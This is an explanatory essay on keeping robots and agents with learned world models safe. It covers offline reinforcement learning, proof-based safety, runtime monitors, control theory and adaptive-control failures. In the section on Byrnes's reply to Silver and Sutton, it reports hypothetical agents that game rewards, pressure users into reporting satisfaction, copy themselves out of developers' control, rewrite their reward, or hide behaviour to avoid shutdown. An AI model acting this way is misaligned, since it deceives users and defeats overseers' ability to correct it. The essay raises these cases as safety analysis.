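A cautious agent refuses useful actions along with dangerous ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. In the recorded data, one action earns a reward half the time and the other never appears. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always takes the recorded action, even if the other would earn a reward every time.

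Their alternative, Neubay, was first released in December 2025. It replaces the penalty with a distribution over possible world models, which it approximates by training 100 models on the same data. Each rollout uses one model from start to finish, and the policy has a memory of what has happened so far. Training rewards the policy for doing well on average across the models, so it learns to work out from experience which model best fits the world it is in. In the two-action example, the policy tries the unrecorded action a few times and then keeps whichever action gives more reward, so it risks a small loss for a possible large gain.

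Neubay still uses uncertainty, but to decide when to end a rollout. It stops when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. This allows rollouts of several hundred steps. They need to be that long because each one ends with an estimate of all later reward, which is often much too high for untried actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 5% after 300. When Ni and colleagues made the stopping rule much stricter, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets.

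Neubay was tested on 33 datasets of simulated robot tasks. The table compares its average scores with those of the best pessimistic method that uses a world model. Random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Tasks | Datasets | Neubay | Best pessimistic rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, narrower data (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
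| Handling objects (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The pessimistic method compared with Neubay is the same in the first two rows but different in each of the others, and picking the best one for each set of tasks somewhat favors the pessimistic methods. Neubay set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. Its results varied with the quality and coverage of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On one of the narrow datasets, which involved a hopping robot, restoring a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Logs from careful drivers also have narrow coverage, so a delivery company would probably do better with a pessimistic method.

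Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, report better scores for a related method, PSPO. PSPO trains ten models, gives more weight to those whose predictions are consistent with its current estimates of future reward, and draws from them at random to build its rollouts. It had the best score on 13 of 18 walking and running datasets and averaged 91.2, against 88.2 for the best rival they tested.

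Lin and colleagues call PSPO free of pessimism, but it is still cautious, because a separate term penalises the policy for moving away from the recorded behaviour, much as Dreamer 4's training did. Without that term, scores fell by 5% to 79%. The model also consistently predicted more total reward than the policy achieved. A pessimistic score is supposed to be a lower bound on what the policy will achieve, which an operator could use to decide whether to deploy a robot. PSPO gives up that bound to get a better policy.

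Averaging over models has two further drawbacks for safety. First, a plan that works very well in 99 models and kills someone in the hundredth can still have an excellent average, depending on how heavily the reward counts a death. Second, Neubay's advantage comes partly from trying actions at run time and using the feedback, even though its weights stay fixed. Some of those actions are ones nobody has tested. A bad trial means a missed payment in the two-action example, but it could cause a collision if the untried action is late braking.

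The scores also depend partly on new data. Ni and colleagues chose two of Neubay's settings separately for each dataset by running the finished policies in the simulator, which serves as the real environment here, and keeping the settings that performed best. They note that this is common in the field, including for the methods they compare against. A company that chose settings this way for delivery robots would be testing dozens of policies on real pavements.

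### Guaranteed safe AI

Proof offers a stronger kind of assurance. A penalty makes dangerous plans less attractive, while a proof can exclude them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
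- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

The certificate can be a proof that covers every possible input, or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. When neither is possible, it can be an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computing time.

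For example, a specification might require a robot to be able to stop within half a metre. The world model is the stopping-distance formula $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$, with the friction of dry concrete, $\mu = 0.6$, and no reaction time. The robot meets the specification if $v \le \sqrt{2\mu g d}$, or about 2.4 metres per second. A verifier can confirm that the robot's controller never exceeds this speed. The robot is then safe in every situation the model describes, including ones it has never encountered, which no number of examples could establish.

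This generality is the main reason Dalrymple and colleagues prefer proof to testing. Testers can miss a serious failure, and their results apply only to conditions similar to those they tested. They give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver stepping in, after which human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars. Even without that change, a million clean miles is weak evidence, since a car that averages three serious failures per million miles would still have a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers gained a deeper theory. The comparison supports the value of theory, although engineers developed that theory partly by studying collapsed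 bridges.

### Guardrails and a limit on the probability of harm

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building safety into the planner. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes an agent that chooses actions by predicting their results with a world model and minimising a cost. Part of the cost is fixed by design, and learning can't change it. Another part, the critic, is a network that learns to predict future costs. LeCun later described some of the fixed costs as guardrails that every plan must satisfy, whatever the task. A delivery robot might have a guardrail that rejects any plan that would bring the robot within half a metre of a pedestrian at more than walking pace, however much time the plan would save.

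Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded in a 2023 essay that the proposal leaves the hard technical problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to write fixed costs that would make a highly capable agent behave well. It is easy to define a minimum distance from pedestrians but hard to define "do not harm people," and a capable planner will find plans that satisfy the written rule and defeat its purpose. The agent's critic may also misjudge the cost of new situations because it learns from past ones. LeCun tends to compare AI safety with the engineering of jet engines, which became reliable through gradual refinement. That is a reasonable answer for robots that fail in small ways, but the refinement depends on feedback from engines in use.

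Byrnes's objection concerns the specification. The guardrails also depend on the world model, because the planner applies them to predicted states. If the model predicts that the robot will stop a metre from a pedestrian, the planner accepts the plan, even if the floor is wet and the robot will slide into the pedestrian.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues address uncertainty about the model in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their predictor considers many theories of how the world works. It starts by giving each theory $\tau$ a prior weight $w_0(\tau)$, and after $t$ observations it has updated this to $w_t(\tau)$ by Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of theories that predicted the observations well. The true theory $\tau^*$ can lose weight through bad luck, but it rarely loses much. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its weight never falls below $\delta\,w_0(\tau^*)$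 at any time. The true probability that an action causes harm is then no higher than

$$\max\left\{P_\tau(\text{harm}) \;:\; w_t(\tau) \ge \delta\,w_0(\tau^*)\right\}.$$

The agent rejects an action if any theory that still has enough weight predicts too high a risk of harm.

Suppose the true theory began with a weight of one in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 1%. Any theory with a weight above one in 100,000 can then block an action on its own. If one theory, with a weight of one in 50,000, is that the floor is wet and full speed carries a 20% chance of a collision, the robot has to slow down. This rule is closer to the meaning of safety used here than a lower bound on average reward, because it directly limits the probability of harm. It can also make the robot extremely cautious, since there may be many odd theories that the data have not yet ruled out.

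The result assumes that the set of theories includes the true one. If every theory in the set describes a dry floor, all of them may predict that full speed is safe, and the predictor can grow more confident as it learns. Someone also has to choose a threshold without knowing the true theory's prior weight. The calculation needs exact weights too, and Lin and colleagues observe that these are intractable for complex dynamics. Their ten models and Ni and colleagues' hundred are rough substitutes, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for them.

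### When the model behind the proof is wrong

All of these guarantees hold only relative to a model. The proof that the robot can stop within half a metre at 2.4 metres per second is correct within its model, but on a mopped floor with $\mu = 0.2$ the robot needs a metre and a half. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem, and their definition requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and to err on the side of caution where possible. This may be achievable for a robot in a closed warehouse, but requiring it on a public street comes close to assuming that the hardest part of the problem has been solved.

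One reply is to prove safety for a set of models. If the verifier has to allow for any friction from 0.2 to 0.6, the speed limit falls from 2.4 to 1.4 metres per second, and the robot can stop in time on both dry and mopped floors. However, the robot is then slower than it needs to be on the many days when the floor is dry. The proof also doesn't cover friction below 0.2, and on ice with $\mu = 0.05$ the robot would slide for two metres. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) discusses a similar learning method, which keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if the policy is an improvement under all of them. Such methods need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments.

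Another reply is to check the assumptions while the agent runs. The delivery robot could compare each gentle stop with the predicted distance and lower its speed limit if it slides farther than predicted. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained mainly in one corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that tracks coverage would mark the route as uncertified. In Delgrange's proposal, a shrinking safety margin can also prompt the agent to collect more data. These checks make a proof much more useful, but they require new observations at run time and sometimes new training data.

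The remaining reply is to leave the learned world model out of the proof. Engineers pair the complex controller with a simple one that they have verified, and a monitor switches to the simple one before the situation becomes unrecoverable. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, known as the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). On the delivery robot, it could work like this:

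1. The learned planner proposes a command for the next tenth of a second.
2. The monitor calculates where the robot would come to rest if it carried out the command and then braked on the most slippery floor allowed for. At 1.4 metres per second, it would travel 14 centimetres during the command and 50 while braking.
3. If the nearest obstacle is more than 64 centimetres away, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller brakes.

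With the monitor in place, the world model can be badly wrong about pedestrians, shortcuts or its own braking without causing a crash, provided that four simpler assumptions hold: friction is at least 0.2, the brakes work, the sensors detect the obstacle, and the obstacle does not move towards the robot. People can measure the first two directly. The glass bus shelter violates the third and a running child violates the fourth, so the monitor would need better sensors and a wider margin. This is the most convincing reply because it requires fewer things to be true. It works best where a safe action such as braking is always available, and it can't operate in open loop because the monitor has to observe the obstacle.

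Proving that agents with learned world models are safe was still mostly a research programme in 2026. Delgrange's paper, which appeared in May in a conference track for new ideas, sets out an agenda and contains no experiments. Delgrange finds that current methods for verifying agents as they learn need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known dynamics, or fail to scale to large problems. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop a predictor along the lines of the 2024 work. The theory of pessimism is more mature, but the sharpest results Chen and colleagues present are for environments with a finite list of states and fixed transition probabilities, unlike a street with pedestrians and weather.

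## The case that feedback cannot be removed

The monitor in the Simplex design has to observe the obstacle, and checking a proof's assumptions while a robot runs also requires new observations. People who think feedback is indispensable would expect this, because they believe that every model is at least slightly wrong, that some systems magnify small errors, and that only a signal from outside the model can reveal how large the errors have become. The most precise version of this argument comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system such as an aircraft near its intended state.

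### Reversing with a trailer

Suppose the delivery robot has to reverse with a small trailer. If the trailer is slightly out of line, reversing pushes it further out. Let $x_t$ be the trailer's angle at step $t$, and $u_t$ the change in angle that the robot's steering produces. For small angles, the trailer really follows

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t,$$

but the robot's world model has 1.1 in place of 1.2.

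The trailer starts 5 degrees out of line. The model predicts 5.5 degrees at the next step, so the robot steers by −5.5 degrees to cancel it. Without steering, the angle would have reached 6 degrees, so half a degree remains. In open loop the robot does nothing more, because its model predicts that the trailer will stay straight. The remaining angle grows by 20% a step and after 13 more steps exceeds the original 5 degrees.

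In closed loop, the robot remeasures the angle after each step and applies the same rule, $u_t = -1.1\,x_t$. Each correction leaves $1.2x_t - 1.1x_t = 0.1x_t$, so the deviation shrinks tenfold per step. The table gives the angle in degrees. Its last column is for a much shorter trailer, which swings out faster and has a true factor of 2.3.

| Steps | One correction | Correction at every step | Correction at every step, short trailer |
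|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 0.00005 | 12.4 |
| 14 | 5.35 | practically 0 | 64.2 |

The model is equally wrong in the first two cases, but feedback stops its error from building up over more than one step. If the true factor is $a$ and the model's is $\hat{a}$, this rule multiplies the deviation by $a - \hat{a}$ at every step, so the deviation shrinks as long as that number lies between −1 and 1. A robot whose model uses 1.1 can therefore handle any true factor between 0.1 and 2.1. In open loop, with a true factor above 1, the model must be perfect to keep the deviation from growing.

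The short trailer is outside that range. Since $2.3 - 1.1 = 1.2$, the angle grows by a fifth at every step, even though the robot measures it perfectly and corrects it every time. (By 64 degrees the equation no longer holds, but by then the trailer has jackknifed.) A stronger correction of $-2x_t$ would leave only $0.3x_t$, but the robot has no reason to steer harder until its model changes. It predicted 0 degrees after the first step and measured 6, so the true factor must be $(6 + 5.5)/5 = 2.3$. A robot that can learn from this would fix its model after one step, while a robot with fixed parameters would repeat the same mistake until the trailer hit its side.

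Feedback can also fail when it arrives late. If the robot steers the original trailer by −1.1 times the angle it saw one step earlier, the trailer swings from side to side, by about 5% more each step. A gentler correction of −0.4 times the old angle straightens it. So whether feedback helps depends on having a model that is roughly right about the system and the delay.

### Why a perfect model still needs to look

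Now suppose the model is exactly right, but the robot's measurement of its starting position is off by a millimetre, and the system doubles any error at each step. After ten steps the error is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ millimetres, or about a metre. A better initial measurement helps little, because halving the initial error allows only one more step before the error reaches the same size. To stay within about a metre for twenty steps without new observations, the robot would have to know its starting position to a thousandth of a millimetre. Gusts and bumps would also add errors along the way that no initial measurement could account for.

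Control theorists have worked out how much an agent has to observe. The usual setting is a linear system,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is now a list of quantities such as position, speed and tilt, $w_t$ is random disturbance, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the system evolves and responds to control. The eigenvalues of $A$, written $\lambda_i$, are the system's growth factors. Those larger than 1 in size are unstable, because deviations in the corresponding directions grow unless something corrects them. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can keep the system's deviations bounded only if it receives more than

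$$\sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

bits of information per step about the system's state. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, established this for systems with random disturbances, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter published a closely related result in 2004.

Suppose a system has a single growth factor $\lambda$, and the controller knows only that the state lies in an interval of width $w$. One step later, the system has stretched that interval to $\lambda w$. Steering can move the interval but can't make it narrower. With $R$ bits, the controller can learn which of $2^R$ equal parts the state is in, which narrows the interval to $\lambda w / 2^R$. The uncertainty therefore shrinks only if $2^R > \lambda$, or $R > \log_2 \lambda$.

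The robot with the first trailer needs more than $\log_2 1.2 \approx 0.26$ bits per step. One yes-or-no answer every three steps is enough in principle, and one every four steps is too few. The system that doubles its errors needs more than one bit per step, and a system with both growth factors needs more than 1.26. A camera image contains millions of bits, so the limit rarely constrains a working robot. It matters here because it is above zero for every method of coding and control, even when the controller knows $A$ and $B$ perfectly. *Feedback stabilization of uncertain systems using a stochastic digital link* (2004) finds that when the controller is unsure of the system, the critical rate also depends on that uncertainty.

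The theorem has several limits. If every growth factor is below 1, the sum is zero and deviations die away by themselves. Many tasks can also be stopped. The reversing robot can brake, which leaves the trailer at its current angle, so the theorem applies to it only while it is reversing. A hovering helicopter cannot stop this way. A short task may end before the errors have grown large. Bounded deviations can still be unsafe, since a helicopter that stays within two metres of its intended position can hit a mast one metre away.

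The required bits are run-time observations, which a robot with frozen weights can still receive. So the theorem rules out acting without feedback in an unstable system, but it is not an argument against freezing a model.

### When a model learns from the wrong places

The argument for new training data is different, and it also applies to stable systems. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) analyzes an agent that fits a model to a fixed batch of experience, computes the best policy according to that model, and then runs the policy. "Agnostic" means that the analysis does not assume that the correct model is among those the agent could learn, so it covers misspecification.

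They prove that the resulting policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies, for any other policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{oc}} + \frac{c_{\hat{\pi}} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\, H\, \epsilon.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total cost in the real world, $\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ is the loss from imperfect planning inside the model, $\epsilon$ is the model's average error on the kind of data it trained on, and $H$ converts errors in single predictions into errors in total cost. The mismatch between each policy and the training data is measured by $c_{\hat{\pi}}$ and $c_{\pi'}$, the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the training data include that combination.

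For example, suppose careful drivers braked late in one of every 1,000 recorded moments, and the robot's new policy brakes late in one of every five, a ratio of 200. If the model is wrong only about late braking, it is wrong 0.1% of the time on the recorded data and 20% of the time in use. Nobody can calculate $c_{\hat{\pi}}$ in advance, because the policy does not exist until the model has been built. $c_{\hat{\pi}}$ is also likely to be large, because where data are scarce the model may badly underestimate how bad an action would be, and planning then favours that action.

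The repair that Ross and Bagnell propose is an extension of DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), a method for imitation learning. It alternates between fitting and acting:

1. Fit a model to all the data so far.
2. Compute a good policy for that model.
3. Run the policy in the real system and record what happens. Take half of each new batch from these runs, and the other half from a fixed source of sensible behaviour, such as an expert's demonstrations.
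4. Add the new batch to the data and repeat.

With this method, the term $c_{\hat{\pi}}$ disappears from the bound. The best policy found along the way does nearly as well as any policy whose behaviour the fixed source covers, provided that some model in the class fits the combined data well. That model only has to be accurate where the agent's own policies and the sensible ones go.

The delivery robot's straight-line model of stopping distance shows why a wrong model can be good enough. When the model is fitted only to slow stops, it predicts half the true stopping distance of 34 centimetres at 2 metres per second, so driving fast looks safer than it is. If the robot then drives fast and adds as many fast stops to its data as slow ones, the best-fitting line through zero predicts about 31 centimetres. An engineer would have to add a safety margin for the remaining 3 centimetres or change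 the equation.

Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger on a simulated helicopter whose state consists of 21 numbers. In one task the helicopter had to hover while random forces pushed it around. In a harder version the controls acted one step late, which the linear model could not represent. Each method started from the same rough model and collected 100 new transitions per round, for 50 or 100 rounds. Fitting to fixed data gave good results with only one of three data sources in each version, while DAgger gave good results with all three and ended up hovering better than the expert controller. DAgger also learned from any of the three sources to circle with the helicopter's nose pointing inwards. An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which used the expert's data only in the first round, improved at first and then stopped. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of demonstrations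 in later rounds, because a learner that sees mostly its own behaviour can end up ignoring the data about better behaviour.

The theorem implies that if DAgger fails to find a good policy despite planning well and having a good fixed source, then no model in the class fits the combined data, so the engineers know they need a different kind of model. Engineers can't learn this from fitting to a fixed batch, because the error on the batch can be small even when the policy is terrible.

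This is good evidence that an agent needs data from its own behaviour to become competent, but weaker as an argument about safety. The method finds the model's mistakes by running the policies that those mistakes produced. A crash in the simulator does no harm, and Ross and Bagnell cut training runs short when the helicopter strayed too far. On a pavement, the robot in the first few rounds would brake late because its model is wrong about late braking. The bound limits how badly the final policy can perform, but not how much harm is done during training. An operator would have to make the early rounds harmless by other means, such as an empty car park, foam obstacles or a Simplex monitor.

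### A crude model and a few real trials

One way to reduce that harm is to need fewer trials. The University of Washington lecture notes *Iterative Learning Control* explain that methods without a model generally need a great many. Ross and Bagnell tried one such method on the hovering task, and it performed poorly even with five times as much data per round. Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006), in *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*, reported near-optimal performance in a real system from a crude model and a few real trials.

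Their method uses real trials to measure how well the current policy does and a crude model to work out how to change it, without trying to learn an accurate model. After each trial, the algorithm adds whatever offset would make the model reproduce that trial exactly, then uses the corrected model to choose the next change. The paper gives the example of a learner driver who oversteers on a left turn and steers less the next time, without needing an accurate mental model of the car.

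Suppose the robot has to turn 90 degrees. In its model, each degree of steering produces one degree of turn, but the true figure is 1.2.

- On the first trial it steers 90 degrees and turns 108, so the offset is 18.
- On the second it steers 72 and turns 86.4, so the offset becomes 14.4.
- On the third it steers 75.6 and turns 90.7.

Three trials bring the error below one degree, although the model still has the wrong figure for steering. The mechanism is the same as with the trailer, except that each correction follows a whole trial instead of a single time step. It also has the same limit, which is that the model has to be right about which way steering turns the robot and roughly right about how strongly.

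The corrected model works for the turn the robot practised but for little else. If the robot used its latest offset for a 45-degree turn, it would turn about 36 degrees, as far off as the 54 degrees it would have turned with no correction. DAgger needs many more rounds but produces a model that is useful in the states its policies have visited. The method of Abbeel and colleagues also relies on the system behaving the same way each time. If the floor is dry on one trial and wet on the next, an offset learned on the dry floor can make the turn on the wet floor less accurate.

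Both methods stop learning at some point, so they support a period of feedback before deployment more directly than they support an agent that never stops learning.

### Learning from a continuing stream of experience

David Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the field's founders. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that the most capable agents will learn mainly from their own interactions with the world over months or years, and only secondarily from human data. Such an agent would plan with a world model and keep correcting the model as its predictions turned out wrong. For instance, a health assistant might predict how recommending a gym would change a user's heart rate and sleep, then compare the prediction with readings from a wearable device.

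Silver and Sutton give a partly historical argument that past data is not enough. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by making predictions and running experiments. Silver and Sutton argue that without that contact with the world, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

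Silver and Sutton claim that learning from experience has three safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or society changes, and can detect when its behaviour is upsetting people, whereas a fixed system may continue unchanged. Second, people can gradually correct a badly chosen goal. Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level system in which the lower level pursues measurable signals such as heart rate or steps taken, and the upper level uses the user's reported satisfaction to adjust which signals count and how much. Third, experience in the physical world takes time, which may slow any rapid self-improvement by AI. A drug trial, for example, can't finish overnight however clever the agent is.

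The first benefit, as in the short trailer example, is that a learner can correct a factor that a fixed model would always get wrong. But the chapter contains no experiments on safety, and Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that acts alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that learns less from human data may be harder to understand.

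Steven Byrnes, who had objected to LeCun's guardrails on similar grounds, responded in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will probably be reinforcement learning agents that plan with a model, but disagrees that feedback would keep them safe. His reasons concern the goal, the timing of feedback and the agent's ability to anticipate it.

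An agent that maximises steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. Byrnes argues that letting an upper level adjust the reward doesn't help if every reward it can choose has such a loophole. For example, an agent that maximises reported satisfaction could pressure the user to report being satisfied.

His point about timing applies most directly to world models, because the agent judges a plan by a learned estimate of its value and receives the real reward only after it has acted. For most mistakes that is soon enough, since the agent will have a better estimate next time. But if the agent copies itself out of its developers' control or rewrites its own reward, the correction may come too late.

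Byrnes also describes how developers fix agents today. They train one, see what it does, turn it off and change something. He calls this "a great approach for today" and expects it to keep working for some time. It would fail once an agent could foresee that certain behaviour will get it switched off and could plan around that, for instance by hiding the behaviour.

This last objection depends on an agent far more capable than a delivery robot, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution, although he thinks one probably exists. The point about timing applies to simpler agents too. Feedback works on the trailer because each step's error is small and the robot can undo it. If a single step can do irreversible harm, feedback that arrives after the step cannot prevent it, whether the agent is a superintelligence or a robot that brakes too late behind a child. Silver and Sutton's proposal needs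 a way to keep early mistakes small, which their chapter does not provide.

Neither side has changed its position much since. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes added that agents capable of open-ended learning would bring further severe problems. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" and defend a "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every model is an approximation and needs constant updating. They also think catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old skills, can be cured. The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety".

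If the big world hypothesis is right, every world model is misspecified and will stay that way, but that doesn't mean every task needs constant updating. The formula for stopping distance ignores nearly everything about the world, yet a robot that uses it with a cautious value for friction can brake safely for years. How often a model needs updating depends on how fast the relevant part of the world changes and how much error the task can tolerate.

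Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence, which is committed to reinforcement learning as the route to superintelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, and *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it has since recruited several of Silver's former colleagues. Sovereign AI (2026), a British public investor that backs the company, describes the company's systems as "learning continuously". In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Mhatre, an associate of Silver's, says the approach may make AI easier to align because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks that today's chatbots are mostly kind because they learned by imitating people, and that an agent trained from scratch on rewards would not tend to be kind.

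Silver and Sutton may also now differ over what counts as experience. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, write as investors that Silver's system will learn from its own actions "in a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulator. Sutton thinks no simulator is complex enough. This difference matters for safety because simulated experience can run much faster than real time, which would make the natural brake that the two men described in 2025 much weaker. A simulator's responses also depend on what its builders put into it. If they left out wet floors, the agent could not learn there how far it slides on one, however long it practised.

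## The case for freezing a tested model, and what happens when the world changes

An agent that learns from every trip changes slightly with each one. Silver and Sutton regard this as an advantage, but it makes the agent's safety harder to judge, because any test was run on an earlier version. Supporters of freezing would train a model, test it thoroughly, and then stop updating its weights. A frozen agent gets no new training data but still receives observations, so the data-rate theorem is not an argument against freezing.

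Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that the delivery robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 trips. The fleet has to complete about 30,000 trips without an injury, which takes a month at 1,000 trips a day. If engineers retrain the robot every night, each version has only one day of evidence, and a day without injuries rules out only injury rates above about 3 in 1,000. The engineers can argue that today's version is much like yesterday's, which may well be true, but someone has to show it for every update.

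### How an update can make a model worse

New data can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the robot starts with a cautious friction estimate of 0.2 and replaces it with the average over its last 1,000 stops. After a dry month the estimate is 0.6, so the top speed at which the robot expects to stop within half a metre has risen from 1.4 to 2.4 metres per second. At that higher speed, it will need 1.5 metres to stop on the next mopped floor. Data can also be wrong because a wheel sensor is faulty or somebody has tampered with the logs.

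Even correct data can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills, because a network stores its skills in shared weights. For example, a tiny model might predict the robot's stopping distance at 2 metres per second as $a + bx$ metres, where $x$ is 1 on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one. With $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.68$, it predicts 34 centimetres on dry floors and 102 on wet ones. New tyres then shorten wet stops to 80 centimetres but leave dry stops unchanged. During a rainy week, the model trains only on wet stops. Its predictions are 22 centimetres too long, and since both weights contribute equally to the error, training lowers each by 0.11. This corrects the wet prediction but also lowers the dry prediction to 23 centimetres, although dry stops still take 34.

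Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, after training a small network on sums involving the number one and then on sums involving two. The network quickly lost the ability to do the first set as it learned the second. The usual remedy is to mix old data with the new. If the tiny model trains on dry and wet stops together, it settles at $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.46$, which is right for both. Mixing requires keeping the old data and knowing which parts of it are still accurate.

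### How a controller with a stability proof can drift

Engineers have decades of experience with adaptive controllers, which change their own settings while running in response to the errors they measure. By 1980 several groups had proved that such controllers were stable, under assumptions that included knowing how complex the controlled system was. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed that these controllers can become unstable when the real system has dynamics that the model leaves out.

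Their main example is small enough to follow by hand. The controller's designers believe that the output $y$ of the system responds to a command $u$ according to

$$\dot{y} = -y + 2u.$$

The real system also lags about 0.13 seconds behind its commands, as a motor might. In the simplest test, the controller must hold the output at zero. It measures the output as $y_m$ and applies the command $u = -K y_m$, where the gain $K$ determines how hard it corrects. It adapts by the rule $\dot{K} = y_m^2$, so any remaining error raises the gain. A larger gain only brings the output back faster in the designers' model, but in the real system a gain above about 17 makes the late corrections overshoot by more each time.

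Now let a constant disturbance add 3 to the measured output.

1. The gain starts at 0.65, and the measured output settles at 1.3 instead of zero.
2. Because an error remains, the rule raises the gain.
3. The higher gain reduces the measured output to $3/(1+2K)$, which is smaller but never zero, so the gain continues to rise.
4. When the gain passes 17, the system begins to oscillate out of control.

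The table follows from these equations, on the approximation that the output settles much faster than the gain changes.

| Time (seconds) | Gain $K$ | Measured output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 171 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 552 | 15 | 0.10 |
| about 800 | 17 | 0.09 |

For most of those thirteen minutes, the controller seemed to be improving, judging by the measured output. In simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, the output also settled for a long time while the gain drifted, and then the system became unstable. A regular oscillation in the measurements had the same effect at every frequency they tried. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Halving the disturbance makes the drift take four times as long, so a controller with this fault could pass any short test.

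The controller failed faster when the command itself oscillated about 2.6 times a second, because the lag delayed each correction until it reinforced the error it was supposed to cancel. The controller stayed stable at about half that frequency.

The stability proofs were correct, but real systems did not meet their assumptions. An earlier version of the paper, by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods, but the 1985 version accepts them where "safety nets" exist, such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable. In a commentary printed with the 1985 version, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström recommended monitoring whether the incoming signals are informative enough to learn from. If they aren't, the controller can stop adapting or add small test movements of its own. He summed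 this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Another remedy is to limit how far the settings can move. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, proves that a version of this works for linear systems in which the controller can measure every state. In the example above, a cap of 10 on the gain would have prevented the instability.

The simplest argument for freezing is that a controller with its gain fixed at 1 would also have stayed stable indefinitely. But a fixed gain only works if one value suits every condition the machine will operate in.

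### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in very thin air and became powerful as it fell back into the atmosphere, so no single controller gain suited the whole flight. One of the three aircraft therefore carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. The MH-96 changed its own settings in response to new data, but it had no learned world model, so it is only an analogy for the agents discussed here.

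The adaptive controller flew 65 times. Pilots rated it about as highly as the fixed-gain controllers on the other two aircraft, and higher in thin air. It also damped the aircraft's swaying earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain controllers did. However, its gain was often wrong. Slack in the mechanical linkage could keep the gain at its maximum after the air had thickened, and on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

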